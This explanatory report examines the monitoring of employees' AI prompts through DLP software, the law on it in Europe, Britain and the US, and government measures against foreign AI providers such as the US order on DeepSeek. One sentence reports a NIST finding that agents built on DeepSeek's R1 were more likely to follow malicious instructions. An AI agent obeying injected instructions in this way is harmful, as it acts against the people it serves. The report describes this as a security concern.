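*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 233 results from 70 independent samples in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. The table gives the average correlations between monitoring and four outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Counterproductive behaviour means breaking workplace norms, for example by wasting company resources or mistreating colleagues.

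| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Job satisfaction** | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| **Stress** | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| **Performance** | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| **Counterproductive behaviour** | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

On average, monitored workers were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and performed no better. If a company monitors half its staff and stress scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress means that a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

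These correlations varied widely between workplaces. The true correlation between monitoring and stress had a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies, which is larger than the average correlation, so monitoring was probably associated with lower stress in some places. The correlation was 0.27 in studies where the monitoring system gave workers feedback and close to zero where it didn't. The negative correlation with job satisfaction was also stronger where monitoring came with feedback (−0.31) or performance targets (−0.25).

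Monitoring also had a correlation of 0.16 with stress in real workplaces, but none in laboratories. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the harm, which is plausible, since a student in a short experiment has no job to lose. But most of the workplace studies weren't experiments, so these correlations don't prove that monitoring caused the stress or the misconduct. Employers may monitor stressful jobs more closely, and employers with more misconduct have more reason to monitor.

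A larger meta-analysis had similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. The version published in *Personnel Psychology* in 2022, which covers 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It also found more stress among monitored workers, whatever form the monitoring took. The two teams drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

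A newer study, *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), found that monitoring meant to develop staff and monitoring meant to prevent misconduct were both positively related to performance, partly through workers' confidence in their own abilities. The study collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time. The sample is small, and without random assignment the study can't rule out that better-run companies monitor more. Still, the result suggests that the average effect of zero needn't hold everywhere.

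### Does this apply to data protection software?

None of these studies tested what happens when an employer records its staff's AI prompts, so their results apply to DLP only by analogy. DLP should be less stressful than performance monitoring because it doesn't count keystrokes or set a target, and a clerk who never handles sensitive data may never see an alert. The weak results in studies without targets or feedback may therefore be a better guide than the overall averages.

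However, reading workers' prompts is more invasive than counting their calls, and Ravid and colleagues found that invasiveness affects workers' attitudes. The employer's stated purpose may also matter. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on digitally managed work, concludes that workers react worst when monitoring signals distrust, punishment or automatic judgment. Siegel and colleagues tried to test the effect of purpose but had too few studies to reach a firm conclusion.

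A DLP log can also become a performance record. If it contains every prompt, a manager could use it to see who relies on AI for basic tasks or who starts work late. Staff have little reason to trust a promise not to do this if the employer can break it without their knowledge. They would have more reason if the software never stored the text.

Monitoring may also lead workers to use AI where their employer can't see it. Siegel and colleagues note that smartphones have made monitoring less useful for limiting personal internet use at work, because people can switch to their own devices. Workers can do the same with AI, and a clerk who switches to a private phone to ask about depression may ask about payroll there too.

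### Europe: necessity and proportionality

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires employers to have a legal basis for using software to process information about identifiable employees. Consent rarely qualifies, because employees can't easily refuse their boss, so private employers usually rely on "legitimate interests". The employer must have a genuine interest, such as protecting payroll data, and must need the monitoring to pursue it. Even then, the monitoring is unlawful if the employees' interests outweigh the employer's.

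Monitoring isn't necessary in this sense if a less intrusive method would work about as well. A separate principle, data minimisation, limits the employer to the data it needs for its purpose. The employer must also tell staff about the monitoring and, if the risk to them is high, assess that risk in writing before monitoring starts.

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, trade union membership, sex life and a few other subjects. An employer can't process it on the basis of legitimate interests alone and must also fit one of a short list of exceptions. A log of everything staff type into chatbots would almost certainly contain such information, which makes full logging much harder to justify than a list of blocked sites.

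The European Court of Human Rights set out more detailed tests in Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, including some to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life, and then dismissed him. The court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

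The judgment tells national courts what to consider in such cases:

- whether the employer told the employee in advance that it might monitor messages, and how
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it reads the content
- whether a less intrusive method was available
- what the monitoring led to for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim
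- what safeguards the employee had, especially against the employer reading content without prior notice

The ruling doesn't forbid employers to read messages, but a ban on personal use isn't enough notice that they might. Bărbulescu knew about the ban, but the Romanian courts hadn't established that he knew his employer might read what he wrote. The payroll clerk could likewise know that personal ChatGPT accounts are forbidden without knowing that the browser records what people type into them.

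### Two French cases

In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company had run software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The software took screenshots every 3 to 15 minutes and recorded periods when an employee didn't touch the mouse or keyboard. If employees didn't make up that time, the company cut their pay. It also filmed its staff continuously, with sound.

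Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, reports that CNIL found no legal basis for the screenshots, partly because they could capture sensitive personal information. The company had told staff about the software only orally, which wasn't enough. It hadn't assessed the risks, and several people shared one administrator account, so nobody could tell who had looked at the data. An employer that logs prompts could easily repeat each of these mistakes. Like screenshots, prompt logs capture information whether or not it relates to the employer's purpose.

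A later ruling was more favorable to employers. CNIL had fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for tracking workers through their handheld scanners. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reduced the fine to €15 million and accepted three of the measurements. One recorded when a worker storing goods scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart, which could indicate a mistake. Another recorded when a scanner had been idle for more than ten minutes, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The court considered it important that these measurements covered particular events and not every movement.

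But Amazon kept all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days, for purposes ranging from planning to staff appraisal, and couldn't show why it needed each one for that long. The court upheld that part of CNIL's decision. According to Freshfields' *What Amazon's fine for "excessively intrusive" employee monitoring tells us*, CNIL had originally taken the stricter view that weekly aggregate statistics would have been enough for some of Amazon's purposes.

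By analogy, an alert when someone pastes a payroll record should be easier to defend than a log of everything staff type, but either could become unlawful if the employer keeps it without a reason. The analogy is imperfect because scanner timings contain no private conversations. The ruling also does not make 31 days a general limit. An employer might justify keeping data about one serious incident for longer, while even a shorter period could be too long for a harmless prompt.

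Large fines for monitoring staff remain unusual. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists employee monitoring among the main subjects of its sanctions in 2025, when it punished 16 organisations over video surveillance of staff. CNIL's fines that year totalled about €487 million, but €475 million of that came from two fines over cookies, the files websites use to track visitors. A large company might regard the likely fine for excessive prompt logging as minor, although it could also have to delete the data or face claims from its staff.

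### Germany: works councils and the ChatGPT ruling

Where German employees have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology for monitoring their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* advises employers to work out which checks an AI system makes possible and which ones they want to use.

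In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court issued what the law firm Littler, which acted in the case, calls the first ruling on a works council's rights over ChatGPT. The employer had published guidelines that let staff use ChatGPT for work through a web browser, with private accounts they had to open at their own expense. The group's works council argued that the company should have obtained its agreement first.

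The court disagreed. The company hadn't installed ChatGPT on its computers, and it couldn't see what employees did in their private accounts. Use was also voluntary, so the court saw no risk of pressure from surveillance, according to Bird & Bird. The company's existing agreement with the works council on browser use covered whatever the browser itself recorded. Staff had to label work done with AI, but SKW Schwarz explains that this didn't count as technical monitoring because they added the labels themselves.

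The company didn't have to negotiate because it had given up control over the data. HR Policy Association (2024), an employers' group, lists the conditions: private accounts, no software on the laptop, no monitoring of network traffic and no contract with OpenAI for log data. An employer in that position couldn't detect the payroll clerk pasting data, and under its own guidelines the clerk would have been using a personal account. If the employer adds a proxy, browser DLP or a business workspace with logs, it can no longer rely on the ruling.

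Employers that want such controls usually sign a works agreement. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, sets out the main points of a works agreement on AI. For the payroll office, the agreement could state which alerts the software creates, who may open them and whether the employer may use them in a disciplinary case. The agreement takes time to negotiate, but it protects the clerk better than a company policy that the employer can change alone.

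### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses biometric data to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore can't use AI to look for signs of anger or burnout in biometric data such as the typing patterns of someone writing a prompt. The ban doesn't cover inferences from the prompt's text alone.

The act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, have competent people oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a new date of 2 December 2027.

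A classifier that only detects Social Security numbers in a prompt probably isn't evaluating anyone. Software that combined each person's alerts into a risk score would come much closer to meeting the definition. The GDPR applies to both, regardless of the delay.

### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, and Bărbulescu still applies there. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published guidance requiring that monitoring of workers be necessary, proportionate and transparent. The ICO warns that software capturing workers' screens to track productivity is likely to collect too much personal information.

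Lewis Silkin describes one of the ICO's examples, in which senior managers can view automatic webcam pictures to check that remote staff are at work. The ICO considers this likely to break the law because the employer could look at login times instead and ask about any discrepancy. By the same reasoning, the payroll clerk's employer doesn't need to read the conversation to find out which account the clerk uses.

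Separate British regulations from 2018 let businesses intercept communications on their own systems for certain purposes, such as detecting unauthorised use, provided they make all reasonable efforts to tell users that this may happen. The regulations cover the interception, but what the employer then does with the prompts must still meet data protection rules.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law for employees, and its rules depend more on notice and consent than on proportionality. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting electronic communications unless one party has consented. Employers usually obtain consent by having staff accept a policy that says the company may monitor its systems. The Act also exempts equipment used in the ordinary course of business, but Congress wrote that exception with telephones in mind,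 so it is a less certain legal basis for using a proxy that decrypts web traffic.

The same law protects messages stored by an outside provider. An employer may generally search its own business workspace, but if its monitoring software recorded the clerk's personal ChatGPT password, the employer couldn't use it to sign in and look for the payroll record. Some states restrict interception further. California requires all parties to consent in many situations, which raises the question of who the other party is when an employee writes to a chatbot.

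Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor staff email, phone or internet use to tell new employees in writing, get their acknowledgement and post a notice where staff can see it. The state attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

New York exempts systems from its notice requirement if they manage the volume or type of internet traffic, don't target a particular person, and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A filter that blocks a chatbot for everyone might qualify, but DLP that sends the clerk's name to an investigator probably wouldn't. Giving notice is so easy that an employer has little reason to rely on the exemption.

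Telling employees they are monitored doesn't make every use of the data lawful. Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees when they discuss pay and conditions together, whether or not they have a union, and employers may not spy on those discussions. An employer that searched its prompt logs for the word "union" could break this law even if everyone had signed the monitoring policy. Still, a New York employer could generally log every prompt far more easily than a French one.

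### The employer's case for monitoring

Employers also have duties to the people whose data their staff handle. The payroll record belongs to another employee, who gave the company a Social Security number and bank details because the job required it. That employee can't see what the clerk types or prevent the leak. If the employer does nothing to protect the record, the clerk keeps more privacy while the colleague's data stays at risk.

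The GDPR requires the employer to protect personal data with measures suited to the risk. If a breach is likely to put people at risk, the employer must report it to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, and if the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. All US states also have breach notification laws. Without a record of what the clerk sent, the employer might have to warn everyone on the payroll, or might never learn that it should warn anyone.

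Records can also matter in court. A thief in Denmark stole a laptop with data on about 20,000 residents of a municipality, and some of them sought compensation. In December 2025 the Danish Supreme Court rejected their claims, ACA-Europe reports. Fear can count as harm under the GDPR, but the claimants had to show that theirs was real and objectively justified, and there was no proof that anyone had opened the data. In the clerk's case, the colleague could use a log as evidence that the record reached OpenAI. The employer might use the same log to show that the clerk sent one record and not the whole payroll.

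Monitoring can also protect the person being monitored. A log might clear a worker blamed for a leak if someone else using the same computer, or a malicious extension, copied the data. The law also requires some employers to keep records. US brokers, for example, must keep their business communications for at least three years.

These are strong reasons to monitor the movement of payroll data, but weaker reasons to keep every conversation. The colleague gains nothing when the employer stores the clerk's questions about depression, and the payroll record could also leak from a large store of prompts.

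### Three designs for the payroll office

Suppose the clerk's employer can choose between three designs. It could log every prompt and answer, log only the prompts that software flags, or check text on the laptop and block what the rules forbid, without keeping any of the text. The table applies the legal tests to each design, assuming the employer has told its staff about it.

| | Log everything | Log violations only | Check on the device, keep no text |
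|---|---|---|---|
| **What remains after the clerk's paste** | The payroll record and all the clerk's other conversations | An alert with the clerk's name, and perhaps the flagged text | Nothing, or a count of blocked prompts |
| **European necessity test** | Hard to pass for all staff | Can pass with narrow rules and a short retention period | Easiest to pass |
| **German works council** | Must agree | Must agree | Must agree if the software reports anything about individuals |
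| **US federal law** | Usually lawful with consent | Usually lawful with consent | Little risk |
| **New York notice** | Required | Required | Sensible, though the exemption may apply |
| **Evidence if the detector misses a leak** | Yes | No | No |

If a clerk describes a record in words and the detector misses it, only full logging lets an investigator find it later. But to get that evidence from personal accounts, the employer has to store everyone's private conversations, including those of staff who never handle payroll data. A European employer would struggle to show that it needs to do this. It would have a better case for fully logging one team for a few weeks after finding evidence of a serious leak.

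Logging only violations follows the approach that the Conseil d'État accepted for Amazon's scanners, where a specific event triggers the record. The fairness of this approach depends on the detector, because most alarms can be false when sensitive prompts are rare. If the software flags a clerk's question about a personal bank loan and saves the text, an investigator will read a private question unrelated to the company. A saved alert can also contain another copy of the Social Security number that the employer was trying to protect.

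The employer can reduce both problems by leaving the text out of its alerts. An alert might state that someone in payroll tried to send one Social Security number to a personal ChatGPT account at 10:14, and that the browser blocked it. The system could replace the clerk's name with a code and require a second person's approval before anyone looks up the name. It could delete records of individual blocked attempts after a few days and keep only weekly totals for each person. The employer could still notice if the same person had tried 40 times, which is unlikely to be an accident.

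Software that checks prompts on the device still processes personal data when it reads them, so the GDPR still applies, but no investigator sees the text and the text can't leak from a log. In Germany, the works council would have a weaker claim to be involved if the software reported nothing, although the employer would probably do better to involve it anyway. Staff can't easily verify what the software keeps, and an agreement that lets the council inspect the settings would give them a reason to trust it.

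This design requires the detector to run on the laptop, where pattern matching works well but small language models still miss a lot. Nobody can review a wrongly blocked prompt unless the clerk chooses to report it. The employer also learns little about what the detector misses, so it can't use real mistakes to improve its rules. It could instead test the detector on invented payroll records, which would reveal many of the detector's weaknesses without using anyone's conversations.

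Because the employer's rule covers accounts as well as data, the employer can also use an account restriction header to keep staff out of personal ChatGPT accounts. This doesn't require recording any prompts, because the proxy can discard the decrypted content immediately. The clerk would then have to ask ChatGPT about depression on a private phone, but the employer wouldn't have a copy of the question.

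Where such a header works, a European employer would struggle to argue that it must read everyone's prompts to enforce a rule about which accounts staff use. The employer would still need some DLP for other chatbots and for data that staff may not enter even into the business account. For those, it could start with checks on the device and alerts that omit the prompt text, and save the text only when an investigator has a specific reason to suspect a leak.

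## When the provider is beyond the reach of the law

The payroll clerk's employer can have OpenAI enforce its account rules because the two companies have a contract. A government that objects to a foreign AI company may have no contract with it, and the company may ignore the government's courts. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. When Italy's data protection authority asked how DeepSeek handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, but it had no way to inspect servers in China.

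DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so people can use them without sending anything to the company. A government's options therefore depend on who runs the model.

### Who runs the model

DeepSeek's own chatbot sends users' prompts to servers abroad. A government can issue orders to DeepSeek, but it can only rely on compliance from organisations in its own territory, such as public agencies, internet service providers and app stores. OpenAI and Anthropic choose to exclude some countries, but that doesn't help a government that wants to exclude a provider.

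A government can regulate the use of a foreign model if a domestic company runs it. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their cloud services in January 2025. Their customers' prompts go to Microsoft or Amazon, not DeepSeek. The government can order the host to keep records, refuse certain requests or stop offering the model. But the host didn't train the model and inherits any flaws in its weights.

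When the model runs on the user's machine, the government can give orders to its staff, to websites in its territory that distribute the weights, and to users. In January 2025 US Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing AI technology developed in China that might have covered downloads. To enforce such a ban against people who already had the files, the government would have to search their computers, because a model running offline produces no network traffic.

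| Where the model runs | Whom the government can order | What an order can achieve | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A foreign provider's servers** | Public agencies, internet service providers, app stores | Less data sent to the provider, and a service that is harder to reach | Data the provider already has |
| **A domestic company's servers** | The host | Records, filters or withdrawal of the model | Flaws that come from training |
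| **The user's own machine** | Public agencies, download sites, users | Removal from official computers, and fewer sources of the files | Copies people already have |

### The US order on DeepSeek

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order that bans DeepSeek from civilian agencies. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the notice the next day. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had issued the order as Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, with a release date of 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

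Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky suppliers from its purchases. The act set up a council chaired by an official from the White House budget office, with members from several departments, including Homeland Security, Defense, Justice and Commerce (GovInfo). The council recommends orders, and the Director of National Intelligence issues them for intelligence agencies, the Department of Defense for defence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security for civilian ones (Crowell & Moring, *Off the Supply Chain*). The intelligence director issued the first such order in 2025, against the software company Acronis.

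The DeepSeek order covers the roughly one hundred agencies of the civilian executive branch, but not their national security systems. The agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately, and take those companies' products off approved lists and online purchasing sites. They must also remove any DeepSeek products they already have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception.

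An agency has 60 days to request an exception in writing. It must give a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical task, and can propose other safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant the request. Agencies can also use this procedure to ask for more time, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The notice doesn't specify how to count the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public could read the order. A software supplier that first heard of it in October would have been too late to ask a customer agency to apply.

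Until agencies have removed everything, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, add logging and controls on outgoing data, and flag unusual activity. Many agencies already have the tools for this, since the tools are much the same as those private employers use against shadow AI.

### The reasons and the objection

Most of DHS's reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services broad access to private companies' systems. DeepSeek collects identifying information when people open accounts and may track their devices. DHS warns that prompts from government staff or vendors could therefore give China "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes.

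The company DeepSeek could be forced to hand over prompts to China, which is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's own service even without proof that China has read any. But that reason doesn't apply to a DeepSeek model that Microsoft hosts in the United States or to one that runs offline.

DHS also warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Its evidence is weaker here, because the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app rather than in the models. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written analysis of the text, points out that DHS cites neither of two NIST evaluations of DeepSeek's models. The one from September 2025 would have supported the warning better. It found that agents built on one version of R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading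 US models. Moving the model to an American server doesn't remove that weakness.

The day after the order became public, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. The objection is unconvincing for an agency's own use of DeepSeek's chatbot, since most governments would hesitate to put official data on a rival's servers. It is stronger against the ban on third-party products, because some of them never send DeepSeek anything.

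### How far the order reaches into private companies

The order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The regulations in the eCFR generally don't require anyone outside the federal government to remove a product, except contractors and subcontractors covered by an order.

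A contractor that discovers a banned product must also report it to the agency within three business days, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Within ten business days of that report, the contractor must submit another on what it has done about the product and how it will prevent a repeat.

Experts expect the ban to also influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose for customers outside the government, according to The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). This seems likely for any company that would otherwise have to maintain separate versions of its product for the government and everyone else.

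### The difficulty of tracing an embedded model

To remove products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", an agency has to know which products those are. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) points out that the phrase could mean software that sends requests to a DeepSeek model while it runs, or any program written with DeepSeek's help. Under the broader meaning, an agency would have to rely on the supplier's word, because a finished program rarely shows which chatbot its programmers used.

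Even the narrower meaning causes trouble. Suppose the payroll clerk works for a federal agency, and its payroll software has a button that explains overtime calculations. When the clerk presses it, the laptop contacts the software company's server, which passes the question to an AI model. The agency's network logs show the connection to the software company but not the request to the AI model.

The software company may not know where the question goes either. Many developers reach AI models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to many different providers. Slashdot names two that offer DeepSeek's models, OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway, and warns that agencies could be using DeepSeek without intending to. The OpenRouter passage it quotes describes choosing the best provider for the model the customer requested. By that description, the gateway might send a request for DeepSeek's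 model to an unexpected host, but it would not send a request for another company's model to DeepSeek. Accidental use seems more likely when a developer also lets the gateway choose the model.

Names are unreliable because anyone can modify an open-weight model and release it under a new name. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. Perplexity was open about the model's origin, but another developer might not be. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the order never mentions weights and doesn't define "implementations". A plain reading would cover R1 1776, although its users send nothing to China and Perplexity had removed one behaviour that critics of Chinese models complain about.

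An agency's best option is probably to make suppliers state in writing which models their products use, and tell the agency when that changes. A false statement would then breach a contract with a company the government can sue. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) also treats third-party products as the main difficulty in carrying out the order.

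### Earlier bans and wider proposals

Other governments had acted sooner. On 4 February 2025, Australia's home affairs department told all federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services from government systems and prevent anyone from reinstalling them. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers the same month. The Czech government banned it from state administration in July 2025, after a warning from the national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB. The agency exempted DeepSeek's open models if they run locally without contacting the company's servers.

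The Czech exception fits the reason for the ban because it depends on where the data go. The US order applies to anything DeepSeek made. That rule is simpler to state but harder to carry out, and an agency has to request an exception even to use a model that would send no data abroad.

Parts of the US government had also restricted DeepSeek before the order. Texas banned it from state devices in January 2025, and New York, Tennessee and Virginia took similar steps. Stan reports that a Pentagon technology agency blocked the chatbot the same month, and that the Commerce Department and the Navy banned it on work devices. However, TechSpot reports that the Navy later described its warning as a reminder of an existing rule against using any public generative AI, including ChatGPT, for official work. In December 2025 Congress passed a law aimed at DeepSeek's use in national security systems run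 by intelligence agencies.

Proposals to go beyond government computers have stalled. In June 2026 the White House held off putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on a trade blacklist, although a panel of officials had approved the listings. Such lists usually restrict what Americans may sell to a company, so this one might not have stopped anyone from downloading DeepSeek's weights. China may impose some limits itself. Chan reports that in October Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. If the restrictions covered open weights, they would reduce the supply of new Chinese models but would not affect copies already in circulation.

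American companies have faced government bans too, but they can do more to get the bans lifted. The US House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 because data might reach cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025, the House announced that staff would get Copilot with added legal and data protections. DeepSeek could promise similar protections for its own service, but it couldn't exempt itself from Chinese law.

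### What a device ban achieves

The best-supported aim of the bans on DeepSeek is to keep official data off the company's servers. Agencies can largely achieve this with ordinary tools, by blocking DeepSeek's domain and app on the laptops they manage.

The block doesn't cover private phones. The order also doesn't apply to other Chinese AI companies, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, which are subject to the same Chinese laws that DHS cites against DeepSeek. An agency that wants to keep its data out of China needs a rule that covers all of them.

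A device ban also does not change how a model behaves for everyone else. A government might worry that a foreign chatbot spreads propaganda or helps people commit crimes. Removing it from the tax office's computers protects the office's data, but the public would still get the same answers.

### Green Dam: a filter on every new computer

To control AI use by the general public in the same way, a government would need to put software or settings on devices that people own. China tried this for web content in May 2009, when its industry ministry told manufacturers that every personal computer sold from 1 July had to come with a filtering program called Green Dam Youth Escort. The ministry presented it as a way to protect children from pornography.

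In June, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, published *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*. Green Dam blocked websites on a list and looked for images with large areas of skin colour. It also scanned the text people typed in various programs, much as DLP software scans prompts today. The forbidden phrases included political ones that had little to do with the software's stated purpose, such as references to the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

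The researchers found serious security flaws in less than 12 hours of testing. Any website a user visited could exploit one of them to take control of the computer. Another flaw, in how the program updated its filters, could have let the manufacturer, or an attacker posing as it, install other software. The researchers advised users to uninstall the program immediately.

The ministry postponed the requirement on 30 June, the day before it was due to start. In August the minister said that only schools, internet cafés and other public places would have to use the filter. The security analysis was one of several pressures on the ministry. Chinese users had also mocked the program, and US officials had complained that the rule was a barrier to trade.

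Badly written software was partly to blame, and a competent contractor could have avoided the worst flaws. But a compulsory program would still be riskier than an ordinary one with the same flaw, because it would expose almost every new computer in the country at once. When an attacker took over Cyberhaven's browser extension, only people who had that extension were at risk, and their employers could remove it.

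China now controls chatbots mainly through their providers, which must pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of AI service to the public. That works for companies in China, but for foreign services China relies on blocking access at the network level.

### Kazakhstan's certificate

In 2019, Kazakhstan tried to read its citizens' web traffic using the same method as a company proxy. In July, internet service providers began telling customers to install a government-issued root certificate, which would let the state decrypt their traffic.

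In *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*, Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020) found that the interception targeted 37 domains, mainly social media and communication services, including sites run by Google and Facebook. The interception stopped on 7 August 2019, after about three weeks.

Two weeks later, Google, Mozilla and Apple changed their browsers to reject the certificate even if a user had deliberately installed it. The 2019 interception had already ended, but the change made a repeat harder. When Kazakhstan asked people in its capital to install a new certificate in December 2020, the three companies and Microsoft blocked that one too.

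Technically, the government's certificate was no different from an employer's, which the same browsers accept. The companies based their decision on who was asking. An employee can use a private phone for private matters, but someone whose internet service provider demands a certificate has no other way to get online. Employers also generally own the laptops they inspect.

This protection depends on who makes the browser. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft are American and had little to fear from Kazakh law. Russia set up a state certificate authority in 2022, after Western certificate authorities stopped serving some Russian sites because of sanctions. The browser made by the Russian company Yandex trusts it. A government could therefore inspect its citizens' conversations with foreign chatbots more easily if most citizens used a domestic browser.

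### Removal from app stores

Apple and Google decide which apps people can easily install on most phones, and both companies have offices and assets in many countries, so regulators have turned to their app stores when they couldn't compel DeepSeek directly.

This had some success in South Korea. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 on the recommendation of the privacy regulator, which later found that the company had sent users' prompts to another firm in China without their consent. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in late April. The suspension probably didn't prevent much use, but it gave a company that wanted new customers a reason to cooperate.

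In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's rules on sending personal data abroad or withdraw its app from Germany. The company did neither, so in June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires the stores to examine such a report and make a decision, but the report isn't an order to remove the app.

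The United States has gone further with another Chinese-owned app. A 2024 law set penalties of up to $5,000 per user for app stores that distributed TikTok after January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. Apple and Google removed the app at the deadline and restored it in February, after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. The episode showed that a government can get an app out of the main stores within a day if the penalty is high enough, but that the effect lasts only while companies expect enforcement.

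Removing an app does less harm to a chatbot than to most other services, because a chatbot works almost as well on a web page. It also doesn't affect open-weight models, which people can run in other apps. A government could order internet service providers to block the website too, but Bao and colleagues' estimates of how widely Chinese scientists used ChatGPT suggest that many determined users would still reach it.

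### California's age signals

California chose a milder way to use the device. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's Digital Age Assurance Act in October 2025, and the law as signed takes effect on 1 January 2027. It works as follows:

1. When someone sets up a device, the operating system asks for the user's age or date of birth. For a child's device, a parent enters it.
2. The operating system places the user in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult.
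3. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer asks the operating system for the age group, and then has to treat the user accordingly under other laws.

The law doesn't require an identity document, and the developer receives an age group instead of a birth date. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

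For a chatbot, this would be less invasive than OpenAI's age estimates and selfie checks. The operating system doesn't need to read any prompts. But it relies on what people enter during setup, so a child who sets up the device alone can claim to be an adult.

The law also relies on the app to act on the signal. OpenAI has strong reasons to comply because it does business in California. A foreign provider that ignores regulators could ignore the signal too, and a program that runs a model offline might have no company behind it. The law defines operating system providers broadly enough to raise the same problem with Linux, since volunteers maintain some versions of it. Such a mandate works best on large companies that a state could already regulate.

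### The dispute over scanning personal devices

A more powerful method, called client-side scanning, would have the device check what its owner writes or stores and report violations. It drew public controversy in August 2021, when Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse.

The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a code that stays the same when someone resizes or slightly alters the image. It would compare that code with a list of known abuse images. Apple would be able to review an account only after about 30 matches, and it estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. To make misuse harder, Apple would include in the list only images that child-protection organisations in at least two countries had each listed. It also promised to refuse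 government requests to look for anything else.

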